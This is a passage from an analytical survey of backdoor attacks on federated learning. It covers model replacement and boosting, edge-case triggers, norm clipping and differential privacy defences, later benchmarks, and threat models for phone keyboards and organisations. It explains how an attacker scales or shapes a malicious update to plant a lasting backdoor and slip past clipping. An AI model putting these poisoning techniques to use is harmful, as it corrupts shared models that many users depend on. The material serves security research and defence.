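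In a second set of tests, the attacker controlled a fixed share of all clients and attacked whenever the server selected one of them. The researchers averaged backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds. On the image task, an attacker with 1% of the clients (a single client) did as well as a data poisoner with 20%. On the word task, 0.01% of the clients (8 of 83,293) were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. A server choosing at random would select one of those eight only about once in 100 rounds, so the result depends on the global model keeping the backdoor long after a single attack.

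The researchers give two different figures for how many clients data poisoning would need to match this. They write 400 in the introduction, or about 0.5% of the clients, but 2.5% in the results, which would be about 2,080 clients. Both figures appear in two successive preprint versions. In the abstract of the 2020 conference version, Bagdasaryan and colleagues claim that model replacement greatly outperforms data poisoning but give no number. Data poisoning needed either 50 or 260 times as many clients, depending on which figure is right. Even the smaller ratio supports their claim, but the discrepancy leaves the precise ratio uncertain.

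### Why some backdoors last

After the attack, honest clients continue to train the model they receive. In the one-weight example, this would soon remove the backdoor. Suppose the ten honest clients in the next round each train the weight from 2.5 back to 2.0. Their updates of −0.5 each sum to −5, and the global weight falls by 0.05, a tenth of the 0.5 gap. If the gap keeps shrinking by a tenth each round, it halves in about seven rounds.

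A network with millions of weights can learn both the main task and the backdoor, even though a single weight cannot be 2.0 for one and 2.5 for the other. Bagdasaryan and colleagues regard this spare capacity as the root cause of the vulnerability. Honest clients don't know about the backdoor, so their training erases it only if it happens to change the weights that store it. Backdoors therefore last longer when honest training rarely changes those weights.

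A backdoor therefore lasts longer if the attacker inserts it later in training. In one test, the researchers trained the word predictor for 10,000 rounds and inserted the "pasta from Astoria" backdoor at different points. Backdoors from the earliest rounds quickly disappeared. Early in training, all clients' updates push the model toward the same common patterns, so they add up to a large change that overwrites the backdoor. Backdoors inserted after round 1,000 tended to last for a long time, because the honest updates then mostly cancelled each other out. A client cannot choose when the server selects it, but in this test a backdoor inserted in any of the last 9,000 rounds was likely to last.

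Some backdoors last longer than others. The striped-wall backdoor outlasted the green-car one. The researchers suggest that green cars are more like the pictures honest clients already hold, so training on those pictures is more likely to correct the model's behaviour. In the word predictor, backdoors faded faster when the trigger was a common phrase such as "like driving", which honest users often type and follow with other words, or when the chosen ending was an uncommon word such as "Jeep". The most durable backdoors paired an unusual phrase with a common ending, but even "like driving Jeep" remained effective for more than 20 rounds.

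A more specific explanation is the structure of the word predictor. Rows for individual words make up 94% of its weights, and a client changes only the rows for words in its own text. If the trigger contains rare words, most clients leave the rows for those words as the attacker set them.

Word frequency also affects how large an update the attacker needs. The researchers measured the length of the scaled update required for high backdoor accuracy. For "pasta from Astoria is delicious", it was 53.3. Replacing "delicious" with the much rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5, while the common word "amazing" lowered it to 37.3. Keeping "delicious" but changing "is" to the rarer "tastes" halved the original length to 26.7. The backdoors that needed the shortest updates had the same features as those that lasted longest. Update length matters when a server limits it, a defence the researchers tried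 in a test of differential privacy.

After an attack, the image classifier's backdoor accuracy dropped sharply within a few rounds and then rose again, although the attacker had sent nothing more. The word predictor showed no such drop. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute the image classifier's pattern to the attacker's low learning rate. Training at a low rate produces a backdoored model very close to the current global model, but most of the other models nearby don't have the backdoor. Honest clients train at a higher rate and soon move the global model away from the backdoored one. Because the attack has already shifted the global model in the direction of the backdoor, later training is likely to settle on another model that has it. The attacker could avoid the drop by training at a higher rate, but the update might then be easier to detect.

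These explanations fit the results, but the researchers offer several of them as hypotheses and did not test each one separately. Their tests ran for only 95 rounds after an attack, while training on phones may take thousands of rounds. A backdoor planted shortly before the end of training would not need to survive that long.

### A concurrent attack on one example

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues at Princeton and IBM independently arrived at a similar attack in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018). Their malicious client also multiplied its update to overcome the averaging, a step they called boosting. The attacker usually had a narrower aim, which was to make the global model misclassify one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker.

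The main experiment used 10 clients, one of them malicious, and all 10 took part in every round. The clients trained on 60,000 small greyscale images of clothes and shoes from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. Each client received a random sample of these images, which made a malicious update easier to spot than if the clients had held different kinds of data. With so few clients and full participation, the setup resembles a group of organisations more than a population of phones.

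In the basic version of the attack, the malicious client trained only on the sandal with its false label and multiplied its update by 10, the number of clients. After the third round, the global model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence, and it still became accurate on other pictures. The attack also worked on census data, where the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. But the malicious client's own model performed poorly on everything except the mislabeled example, so a server that tested each client's model separately could have rejected it.

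The researchers then had the client do ordinary training as well, and boosted only the part of the update that came from the false label. In the one-weight model, suppose that ordinary training would change the weight by 0.04 and the false label would change it by 0.5. Cornell's model replacement multiplies the whole change by 100 and sends 54, while boosting only the malicious part sends 50.04. After averaging, the false label moves the weight by about 0.5 under both methods, but under the second the client's ordinary data have no more influence than any honest client's.

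This should matter most early in training, when ordinary updates are still large and multiplying them can distort the model. Bhagoji and colleagues state that boosting the whole update is ineffective before the model has converged. In the Cornell experiments, early attacks worked but soon faded. The settings may explain part of the difference. The Princeton and IBM attacker took part in every round of a run of at most 40 rounds, so it had to work on an unfinished model but could renew the backdoor each time. The Cornell attacker could succeed with one update to a nearly finished model.

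Bhagoji and colleagues also studied the term H, the honest updates that model replacement treats as zero. An attacker that takes part in every round can work out what the other clients contributed last time and assume they will contribute much the same again. Under the exact formula, the attacker would subtract this estimate from the malicious update before sending it. In their tests, this made the attack less successful and interfered with the training of the global model. Starting the malicious training from the model the attacker expected the honest clients to produce worked better. In the second round, the global model's confidence in the false label was 0.82 with this method, compared with 0.63 for the simpler attack. The advantage soon shrank, because the simpler attack had reached 0.99 by the fourth round.

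Their test of data poisoning supports the Cornell finding that averaging dilutes it. They added 1,000 copies of the mislabeled sandal to one client's roughly 6,000 training pictures, and the global model still classified the sandal correctly. Earlier researchers had needed only around 50 poisoned examples in centralised training. Boosting the update did not help, because it also amplified everything else the client had learned and damaged the global model. The result applies to a single malicious client among ten, but in the Cornell image experiment, data poisoning reached high backdoor accuracy when the attacker controlled a fifth of the clients.

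Both groups also reported that their attacks could defeat aggregation rules designed to tolerate faulty participants. Bhagoji and colleagues tested methods that highlight which parts of a picture influence a model's decision. These methods highlighted nearly the same parts for a poisoned model and a clean one, so an engineer relying on them would probably not have noticed the attack.

### Later replications

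Later researchers reproduced the basic effect, but found that it depends on conditions that the first experiments had made favourable.

In 2020, Wu and colleagues used model replacement to create backdoored models to test a defence. In their experiments, the honest updates did not cancel as the derivation assumed, so they replaced the full scaling factor, the number of clients, with a smaller number tuned by experiment. The best value depended on the data and was higher when the clients' data were more alike. With this change, average backdoor accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 99.7% before they applied their defence.

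They had also set up the simulation so that the attack would succeed. Every client took part in every round, so the attacker was always present, and all clients held the same amount of data. Their result confirms that scaling can help a backdoor survive averaging, but also shows that an attacker may have to tune the scaling factor. This is easy in a simulation that can be rerun and much harder in a live system that selects a client once.

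Sun and colleagues changed the assumption about honest data in their 2019 experiments on handwriting by letting honest clients hold correctly labeled examples of the inputs that the attacker wanted the model to get wrong. Backdoors were still possible when the server had no defence, but their success depended largely on the share of clients that the attacker controlled. One would expect this if honest examples help the model unlearn a backdoor, because the attacker then has to keep putting it back. The result also suggests that the Cornell figure of eight clients out of 83,293 reflects a favourable choice of backdoor and would not hold for every input an attacker might target.

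Honest training erodes a backdoor, so other researchers later designed attacks that simulate the honest updates likely to follow and look for changes that those updates won't undo. These attacks require more computation on the malicious client.

That computation may be a weakness. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark that runs published attacks and defences under common conditions on three datasets, found that malicious clients often needed so much extra training time that a server could exclude them with a deadline. The 2018 attacker already made three to five times as many passes through its data as an honest client. This added little time on the Cornell server, where one pass took 0.2 seconds or less, but on a phone with a larger model it could make the attacker miss the round. *BackFed* also found that popular attacks performed less well than earlier papers had claimed. The defences fell short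 of their reputation too, and several severely reduced accuracy or slowed down aggregation.

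## Whether limiting the size of updates stops the backdoor (2018 to 2020)

Model replacement needs one very large update, so the obvious remedy is to limit the size of updates. In norm clipping, the server sets a bound S and shrinks any longer update U until its length equals S:

clipped update = U × min(1, S/‖U‖)

Here ‖U‖ is the update's length, or norm. An update with two entries, 30 and 40, has a length of 50. If the bound is 5, the server multiplies both entries by 5/50 and gets 3 and 4. The update keeps its direction but is a tenth as long. The server leaves updates shorter than the bound unchanged.

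In the one-weight model, the ten honest updates ranged from −0.06 to 0.12, so a bound of 0.15 leaves them all unchanged. The attacker's update of 50 shrinks to 0.15, which moves the global weight by 0.0015 instead of 0.5. In general, a single client can move the global model by at most (η/n) × S in a round, whatever it sends. If the server selects k compromised clients in the same round, they can move it k times as far.

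Clipping limits the length of updates without requiring the server to decide which clients are honest. It shortens unusual honest updates instead of discarding them. If the server uses secure aggregation, it can't see how long each update is, so clients have to prove that their updates are within the limit.

An attacker whose updates are clipped can still move the weight over many rounds. Steps of 0.0015 would cover the full 0.5 in about 333 rounds if honest clients didn't move the weight back, but they may well do so. Suppose the attacker takes part in every round and the nine honest clients each train the weight all the way back to 2.0. When the weight is 2.0 + g, their updates sum to −9g and lower it by 0.09g. This cancels the attacker's 0.0015 when g is about 0.017, so the weight stops rising near 2.017, only 3% of the way to the attacker's 2.5. Whether clipping works therefore depends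 on the bound, the number of attackers, and how strongly honest data contradict the backdoor. Much of the disagreement between 2018 and 2020 came from different assumptions about honest data.

### The first test, on a word predictor

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping as part of differential privacy, a technique for hiding whether any one client took part in training. Its guarantee compares training with and without that client. For any set A of possible final models,

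P(model in A, with the client) ≤ e^ε × P(model in A, without the client) + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. To achieve this, the server clips every update, which caps what one client can contribute, and then adds enough random noise to the average to mask a contribution of that size.

The same guarantee limits poisoning. Let A be the set of models that contain the backdoor. If training without the attacker would almost never produce a model in A, a single malicious client can't make one much more likely, because it can multiply the probability by at most e^ε. For k malicious clients working together, the limit rises to e^(kε), so the protection weakens quickly as k grows. With ε = 0.5, the limit is 1.6 for one client and about 150 for ten.

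In the Cornell test, the server selected 1,000 clients per round. The server sends the bound to every client, so the attacker knew it and could train without restriction, then scale its update to just fit. The backdoor still worked when at least 50 of the 1,000 clients were malicious. Tighter bounds and stronger noise stopped it but also greatly reduced the word predictor's accuracy on its main task. Clipping hindered the attack more than noise did.

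The noise results cover only the easier backdoors. Five of the ten trigger sentences needed updates longer than the bound of 15 in that test, so the researchers left them out of the plot. Fifty malicious clients is also a large number for one round. An attacker with 1% of all phones would average ten and almost never reach 50. The test shows that clipping and noise do not guarantee protection, but they made the attack require far more malicious clients than model replacement, which needs only one.

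### Handwritten digits with honest counterexamples

In 2019, Sun and colleagues tested clipping under more favourable conditions, in a handwriting experiment where honest clients' correctly labelled examples worked against the backdoor. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. In the main tests, the attacker targeted 30 writers, whose 7s made up about 300 images.

The researchers compared attackers who controlled 3.3% and 0.33% of the clients. To make the results easier to read, they mostly had one attacker appear at fixed intervals, every round for 3.3% and every tenth round for 0.33%. Selecting clients at random gave similar results, though the attack was slightly less effective. Even without a defence, the attack worked less well once the malicious share fell below 1%. It also became harder as the number of targeted writers rose from 10 to 50, because the network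 had to learn to misread more styles of 7 and honest clients had more examples to correct it.

The researchers then clipped updates to a maximum length of 3, 5 or 10, and let the attacker know the bound. The server averages 30 updates per round, so an attacker has to multiply its update by 30 to move the global model by the update's original length, assuming equal amounts of data and a server learning rate of 1. To stay within a bound of 3 after boosting, the original update can be no longer than 3/30 = 0.1, which is also the furthest the attacker can move the global model in one round. The bounds of 5 and 10 raise this limit to about 0.17 and 0.33.

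The attacker therefore had to look for a backdoored model very close to the current one. It used projected gradient descent, which adds a correction to ordinary training. Whenever the model has moved too far from its starting point, the attacker pulls it back to the edge of the permitted region.

Limiting the length of updates to 3 stopped the backdoor even with an attacker in every round. It had almost no effect on the main task because most honest updates were shorter than 2. The looser bounds of 5 and 10 did not stop the attack. The original results appear only as curves, but *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) reports that backdoor accuracy fell from 89% to 5% with the bound of 3.

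Sun and colleagues also combined the bound of 5 with a small amount of Gaussian noise, which weakened the backdoor further without hurting the main task much. They called this "weak" differential privacy because the noise was too small to give reasonable privacy. The exact amount of noise is unclear because the paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance for each weight, while the plot gives it as the standard deviation. A variance of 0.025 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.16, roughly six times the value in the plot.

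These results were good evidence that clipping can stop a backdoor with little loss of accuracy when attackers are few and honest data contradict the backdoor. But the margin was narrow, since a bound of 3 worked and a bound of 5 didn't. The researchers had no method for choosing the bound or the amount of noise, which an engineer would have to set without seeing the attack. They also acknowledged that an attacker who expects to take part in several rounds might find a better strategy than the one they tested.

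### Backdoors on inputs that honest clients rarely hold

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues replied in *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020). They chose inputs that honest clients rarely have, which they called edge cases. Formally, a set of examples is a p-edge-case set if each input in it has a probability of at most p under the input distribution, for some small p above zero. Edge cases are not necessarily difficult, and a normally trained model may classify them correctly.

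If no honest client has a picture like the attacker's, none computes a gradient that corrects the error, so honest training can erase the backdoor only by accident. In the one-weight model, the honest clients' pull of 0.09g disappears, so the attacker's small steps add up.

The researchers built five such backdoors:

| Data | Clients in total | Clients per round | Edge-case inputs | What the attacker wants |
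|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 | 30 | 7s from 19th- and 20th-century Swedish church records | "1" |
| ImageNet pictures | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated label |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
| Reddit posts | 80,000 | 100 or 10 (the paper gives both) | Sentences about Athens | A negative last word |

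An attacker can't look at other clients' data to see which examples are rare, but it can use the global model to estimate this. Wang and colleagues fed a model ordinary digits, recorded the values in its second-to-last layer and fitted a probability distribution to them. The Swedish digits were much less probable under this distribution than ordinary test digits, so an attacker could use this method to choose rare examples.

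They tested three attacks. In the weakest, the attacker only poisoned its data and trained as instructed. In the second, it used projected gradient descent to stay within the clipping bound. The third added the scaling from model replacement, again within the bound. When they tested defences, an attacker took part once every ten rounds, and the server clipped updates at 2 for the pictures and digits and 1.5 for the tweets.

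All three attacks got past clipping. Clipping slowed down plain data poisoning, but the backdoor still built up over repeated rounds. In 2018, by contrast, data poisoning by a single client had achieved almost nothing. The attacker did have to choose the share of edge cases in its data carefully. Too few made the backdoor weak, and on some tasks using only edge cases also worked less well. The researchers report that controlling 0.5 to 1% of all clients was enough. Attackers who took part less often needed more rounds.

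The 2020 digit experiment comes closest to a direct comparison with 2019. It used the same dataset and number of clients, and the attackers again tried to make the model label 7s as 1s. Its bound of 2 was tighter than the bound of 3 that had stopped the earlier attack, but the two groups trained their models somewhat differently, so the bounds aren't strictly comparable. Most of the 2020 results also appear only as curves. The most important difference was probably which 7s the attackers used.

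Another experiment, in which the researchers gave some of the edge cases to honest clients with correct labels, supports this explanation. On all five tasks, the attack weakened as honest clients received a larger share, though it was still fairly strong when those clients held half of the edge cases. The 2019 and 2020 results are compatible because clipping works much better when honest clients' data correct the backdoor.

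Adding noise to the global model defended against the edge-case backdoor on CIFAR-10 but lowered the model's accuracy. As the noise increased, accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes fell further than overall accuracy. A defence that removes what the model learned from rare malicious examples may also remove what it learned from rare honest ones. Smaller networks were also harder to backdoor, as one would expect if backdoors use spare capacity, but they were worse at the main task.

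Choosing a rare input makes a backdoor last longer but limits the damage. Wang and colleagues accept that edge-case backdoors would affect few users, but worry that the failures would fall on small groups, such as people in particular ethnic dress. An attacker who wants a keyboard to recommend a brand to millions of people needs a common phrase, and backdoors on common phrases fade faster. One rare input is enough if the attacker can choose what the model sees, for example by holding up an unusual object to a camera.

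### What the theorems prove

Wang and colleagues also gave mathematical reasons to doubt that any defence could be complete. Their main theorem connects backdoors with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that an ordinary trained model misclassifies them. Researchers have not found a general way to prevent adversarial examples.

The theorem concerns fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Each unit outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged (a ReLU unit), and the weights in each layer have a norm of at most 1. Take one layer with weights W, and list its inputs for every clean example and every edge case as the rows of a matrix X. Assume that these rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Assume also that each edge case has an adversarial version: some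 change shorter than ε makes the clean network give it the attacker's label. Then there are new weights W′ for that layer that produce the attacker's label on every unaltered edge case and leave the output on every clean example exactly as it was. Moreover,

‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε × √(number of edge cases) / ρ

where ρ is the smallest singular value of X, a number that approaches zero as the rows come closer to being dependent.

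In the proof, the attacker chooses the layer's weights to meet two requirements. The layer must respond to each edge case as it used to respond to the adversarial version. The later layers haven't changed, so they turn that response into the attacker's label. The layer must also respond to clean examples as before. Both requirements are linear equations in the weights, and the equations have a solution because the rows are independent. The bound describes the smallest solution.

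Unusual inputs help the attacker because a smaller change to the weights can alter the output on them without affecting clean examples. Suppose a layer has two weights, and the clean example enters it as (1, 0) and the edge case as (0, 1). Adding 0.2 to the second weight raises the output on the edge case by 0.2 and leaves the clean output unchanged. If the edge case entered as (1, 0.1), much closer to the clean example, the attacker would have to add 2 to the second weight, ten times as much, to get the same result.

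Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. That is true of a defence that guarantees that no backdoored weights exist. But a server only has to keep training from ending at such weights, and the theorem doesn't show that a client with clipped updates can move the average to W′ or keep it there.

The independence assumption is also hard to satisfy. A layer with 1,000 inputs can have at most 1,000 independent rows, so to cover all 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, some layer would need at least 50,000 inputs. The theorem guarantees the altered network's accuracy only on the clean examples in the list, not on new pictures.

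Two further results concern detection. In the first, the defender has the trained network f and a function g that gives the correct answer for every input. The defender wants to know whether f and g differ on any input whose numbers all lie between 0 and 1. The researchers prove that this problem is NP-hard by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions with three terms each. For any such list, they construct an f and a g that differ on some input exactly when the list can be satisfied. A fast method that could always tell whether f and g differ would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

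This worst-case result, if correct, rules out a fast method that works on every network, but a useful detector only has to work on most of the backdoors that attackers plant in networks trained on real data. The problem also counts every difference from g as a backdoor. An image classifier that nobody has tampered with but is only 92% accurate also differs from the correct answers, so a perfect solution would flag it, and the flag wouldn't show whether anyone had tampered with it.

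The second detection result is that a backdoor can occupy so small a region of inputs that gradient-based searches will almost certainly miss it. The proof assumes that each input's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it constructs two functions. One is always zero, and the other is zero unless the average of the input's values passes a threshold. With a threshold of 3/4 and 784 values, the number of pixels in a small digit image, fewer than one random input in 10^42 would pass. Everywhere else both functions are flat, so the gradient gives the search no direction. The printed proof sketch sets the threshold at 1/2, which half of all inputs would pass, but any fixed threshold above 1/2 repairs the argument.

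The theorem assumes that images are evenly spread random pixels, which real pictures are not, and it doesn't show that backdoors in trained networks are surrounded by such flat regions. A defender who could read the weights of this simple construction would spot the backdoor immediately. The theorem shows that one kind of search can't find some backdoors, but the experiments are better evidence about what a server would face.

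### Different results on different data

Naseri and colleagues tested clipping and weak differential privacy on four datasets, with one attacker in each of 300 rounds. They set out to reproduce the 2019 digit experiment but used 2,400 clients and an artificial trigger, a single white pixel in the corner of the image that made the model read any digit as 0. On the other datasets, the backdoors made the model classify red cars as cats, end sentences about London with chosen words, and label tweets containing "I feel great" as negative.

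The table gives backdoor accuracy under each defence. The last column gives main-task accuracy under full differential privacy, with ε between 1.2 and 3.

| Data | No defence | Clipping | Clipping and small noise | Full differential privacy | Main task under full differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST digits | 88% | 7% (bound 3), 37% (bound 5) | 16% (bound 5) | 6% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 90% | 26% (bound 10) | 14% | 8% | 78% |
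| Reddit posts, three sentences | 78 to 83% | 60 to 70% (bound 10) | 55 to 60% | 39 to 50% | 16% |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 95% | 43% (bound 15) | 35% | 15% | 55% |

The digit results agree well with those of 2019, including the large difference between bounds of 3 and 5. Clipping did much less on the Reddit posts, where the three backdoors still worked most of the time. This task is the closest to a phone keyboard, and the Cornell group had already found that clipping reduced accuracy on it. The choice of bounds may explain part of the variation between datasets, since the researchers report only one bound for each of the three datasets other than the digits. A tighter bound might have stopped more backdoors, but how much it would have reduced accuracy is unknown.

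Full differential privacy protected better in every test, but it reduced main-task accuracy from about 92% to 78% on the digits and from about 80% to 55% on the tweets. Clipping alone left accuracy nearly unchanged. With ε = 3, the formal guarantee still allows one client to make a backdoored model up to about 20 times as likely (e³), so the guarantee alone doesn't explain the low backdoor accuracy measured in these tests.

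The researchers also tried having each client add the noise during its own training, but malicious clients can skip this step. When they did, backdoor accuracy was higher than with no defence, because the noise weakened only the honest clients' training.

### Clipping in tests from 2025

Later tests separate two uses of clipping that the early experiments had mixed together. *BackFed*, the 2025 benchmark, assumed that an attacker controlled 10% of the clients. When the malicious clients used the 2018 attack, sending scaled updates in a single round, clipping reduced backdoor accuracy from 99.4% to 0% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.6% to 0.5% on handwritten characters.

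Clipping did little when the malicious clients instead trained on poisoned data, without scaling their updates, whenever the server selected them over 300 rounds. Edge-case backdoors had a success rate of 46.8% with clipping and 46.6% without it on CIFAR-10, and 93.8% with clipping and 91.6% without it on the handwritten characters. Clipping somewhat weakened a backdoor triggered by a fixed pattern of pixels, lowering its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 58.2% to 48.9%. These updates were probably of ordinary length, so clipping changed them little. Clipping was more effective against an attack that splits its trigger among several clients, lowering its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 37.8% to 9.5%.

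IBA, the strongest attack in the benchmark, succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10, with and without clipping. It adjusts its trigger to exploit the current global model, and the trigger fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything. Much of its success therefore comes from adversarial examples, which no limit on updates can prevent.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, designed an attack against clipping that needed only one malicious client out of 20. The client scaled every update to exactly the bound, as the Cornell attacker had done, and backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 90.5%, compared with 99.6% when the server had no defence. They report that one client was enough at any bound that still let the model learn properly. They assumed an attacker who sees all honest updates before sending its own, which no ordinary client can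 do, but the scaling step uses only the bound. The small number of clients matters more. A single hospital in a consortium of 20 makes up 5% of the clients, but reaching that share in a large consumer system would take millions of compromised phones.

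## Which attackers deployed systems face (2019 to 2026)

How dangerous a backdoor attack is depends on the threat model, meaning what the researcher assumes the attacker wants, knows and can do. Threat models in this field differ so much that two groups can both be right when one reports that a single client defeats norm clipping and the other reports that clipping is enough for real systems.

### What a threat model specifies

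Shejwalkar and colleagues classify an attacker's goal by whether the attacker wants to go unnoticed or disrupt the service, targets particular inputs or all of them, and wants one specific wrong answer or any wrong answer. The green-car backdoor leaves the service running but makes the model label pictures of green cars as "bird". Untargeted poisoning disrupts the service by causing wrong answers of any kind on any input.

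The attacker's knowledge can include the global model, the honest clients' data and updates, and the server's defences. Malware inside the training software can read the global model whenever the server selects that phone. Someone who only types misleading text can't read it, and learns little from the keyboard's suggestions, because the phone makes suggestions with one model while it trains another. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule, including any clipping bound. This follows the cryptographic principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

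An attacker's access to the device determines whether they can change the model update directly or only the data used to compute it. An attacker may act once or keep adapting throughout training.

In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) point out that researchers had made two different assumptions about where malicious clients come from. Some assumed that the attacker takes over less than 1% of the genuine clients, while others assumed that the attacker enrols fake clients until they make up more than 10% of the total.

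Most attacks that use several clients also assume that these clients exchange updates and agree on what to send. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) drops this assumption. Its malicious clients share a goal but never communicate, see no other client's update and know nothing about the server's defences. The paper reports that the attack still got past eight defences in tests on six datasets, so preventing malicious clients from communicating may not be enough to stop them.

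The main papers combine these assumptions in quite different ways:

| Work | Goal | Knowledge | Malicious clients | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Backdoor | Global model | 1 of 100, or 8 of 83,293 | One round, or whenever selected |
| Bhagoji and colleagues | Wrong label for one picture | Global model | 1 of 10 | Every round |
| Sun and colleagues | Backdoor | Global model, clipping bound | 0.33% or 3.3% of 3,383 | Mostly at fixed intervals |
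| Wang and colleagues | Backdoor on rare inputs | Global model, clipping bound | One at a time | Every tenth round |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, data poisoning | Lower accuracy | Aggregation rule | Up to 0.1% | Once, before training |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, model poisoning | Lower accuracy | Global model, aggregation rule | Up to 0.01% | Repeatedly |
| Mozaffari and colleagues | Lower accuracy | Global model, data on any compromised clients | 5 to 30%, fake, compromised or mixed | Whenever selected |
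| Fenaux and colleagues | Backdoor | Global model, defence settings, all honest updates | 1 to 8 of 20 | Every round |

### Two attackers that may be practical

Shejwalkar and three colleagues tried to work out which of these attackers a company should worry about. Two of the four worked at Google, so they had direct knowledge of a production system, but their employer also had an interest in the answer.

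"Back to the Drawing Board" classifies attackers by whether they alter training data (data poisoning) or updates (model poisoning), whether they can see the model, and whether they act once before training or repeatedly during it. It rejects six of the eight combinations. Two are impossible because an attacker who can alter updates can also see the model. Three are dismissed because an attacker with that much control would choose repeated model poisoning, the strongest attack available, over anything weaker. The sixth is repeated data poisoning by an attacker who can't see the model, which the paper considers pointless because the attacker has nothing to adapt to. The two that remain are repeated model poisoning by an attacker who can see the model and one-time data poisoning by an attacker who can't.

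That leaves one-off data poisoning by attackers who cannot see the model, and repeated model poisoning by attackers who can. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic share of malicious clients at up to about 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. Earlier papers on untargeted poisoning had commonly assumed 20 to 50%. The new figures are expert judgements based on surveys and on discussions among specialists, rather than measurements.

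The elimination makes more sense for untargeted poisoning than for backdoors. In 2018, the Cornell attacker needed only one update late in training, which is neither a one-off attack before training nor a repeated campaign. A data poisoner who wants a keyboard to suggest a brand could also adapt without seeing the model's weights, though slowly, by checking each new release for the suggestion and adjusting the poisoned text.

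They argue for such low percentages mostly on financial grounds. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. The attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent access to a network of infected devices (a botnet), or infect a popular app. It would also have to hide from Android's malware scans and device checks, and perhaps pay engineers to keep up with Google's changing software. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that a team with these skills could make money more directly by stealing logins or committing bank fraud. It could also make the infected phones behave as if someone had poisoned their model.

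The cost of controlling a fixed percentage of clients depends on how many clients the app has. At $25 per phone, controlling 25% of Gboard's clients would cost over $6 billion, and controlling 0.01% would cost $2.5 million. For an app with a million users, 0.01% is 100 phones, which would cost $2,500.

The claim that an attacker has better uses for infected phones is also less convincing for backdoors. Changing the keyboard on 100,000 infected phones affects only their users, while a backdoor in the global model reaches everyone who installs the next version. An attacker who wants to influence public opinion may value that reach more than money from fraud.

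### What the practical attackers achieved

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 selected per round. They tested handwritten characters (FEMNIST), small pictures (CIFAR10) and shopping records (Purchase). In the introduction, they give these accuracies for a server that uses plain averaging:

| Data | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
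|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that even plain averaging is "highly robust", but a loss of nine or ten points under model poisoning doesn't fit that description well. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a fall from 85% to between 78 and 82% significant for a real product. The results section also gives different losses for FEMNIST than the introduction does, about two points for model poisoning and five for data poisoning, from a starting accuracy of 82.3%. The two versions can't both be right, and the difference matters because model poisoning is the greater threat in the introduction, while data poisoning is in the results section.

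Their accuracy measure also favours the defender, because they recorded the highest accuracy the global model reached at any point in training. With plain averaging, their model-poisoning client could multiply its update by as much as 10^20, and they note that the global model then stops learning. The highest accuracy may therefore come from a round before the server first selected an attacker. This measure is reasonable if the server tests every version of the model and keeps the best one. But the server can't choose the version with the weakest backdoor this way, because it doesn't know which inputs to test.

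The results with norm clipping support their view much more strongly. Within the practical ranges, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one point on any of the three datasets. Clipping also kept the drop in accuracy below five points in a longer test, in which 0.1% of clients sent poisoned updates over 5,000 rounds.

The damage from data poisoning also depended on how many false examples each client could use. In the figures above, each malicious client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 poisoned examples, while an honest client held about 20 characters or 50 pictures. With at most 1% of clients malicious, the damage on these two datasets was negligible even when each malicious client used 1,000 times as many examples as an honest one. Limiting how much data a phone may train on would therefore be a defence that is easy to apply, provided the phone still runs the prescribed software.

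Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted poisoning, so their results don't settle the question for backdoors. An untargeted attacker has to overcome the combined effect of all honest training, but that training may do almost nothing to counteract a backdoor on rare inputs. They acknowledge in an appendix that false labels in a client's data can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, but have no effect as untargeted poisoning even when there is no defence.

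### Attackers inside organisations

For cross-silo systems, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical. An attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital whose software is professionally maintained and stay there throughout training. A member that cheated would breach its contract, and one that hacked another member would risk prosecution. They distinguish such a lasting compromise from ordinary data breaches, which they describe as brief and able to steal information but not to change a company's systems.

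They therefore tested only data poisoning by an organisation's users, such as bank customers who supply false records. In a simulation with 50 organisations, it made no difference whether the malicious users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. Even plain averaging withstood the attack, because honest users or honest organisations greatly outnumbered malicious ones.

Their argument that model poisoning is unlikely here relies on deterrence. Contracts and good security make an attack less likely, but they don't reduce the damage one member of a small consortium can do. An intruder also may not need to stay throughout training, because one scaled update near the end can plant a backdoor if the server doesn't clip updates.

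### How often the server selects an attacker

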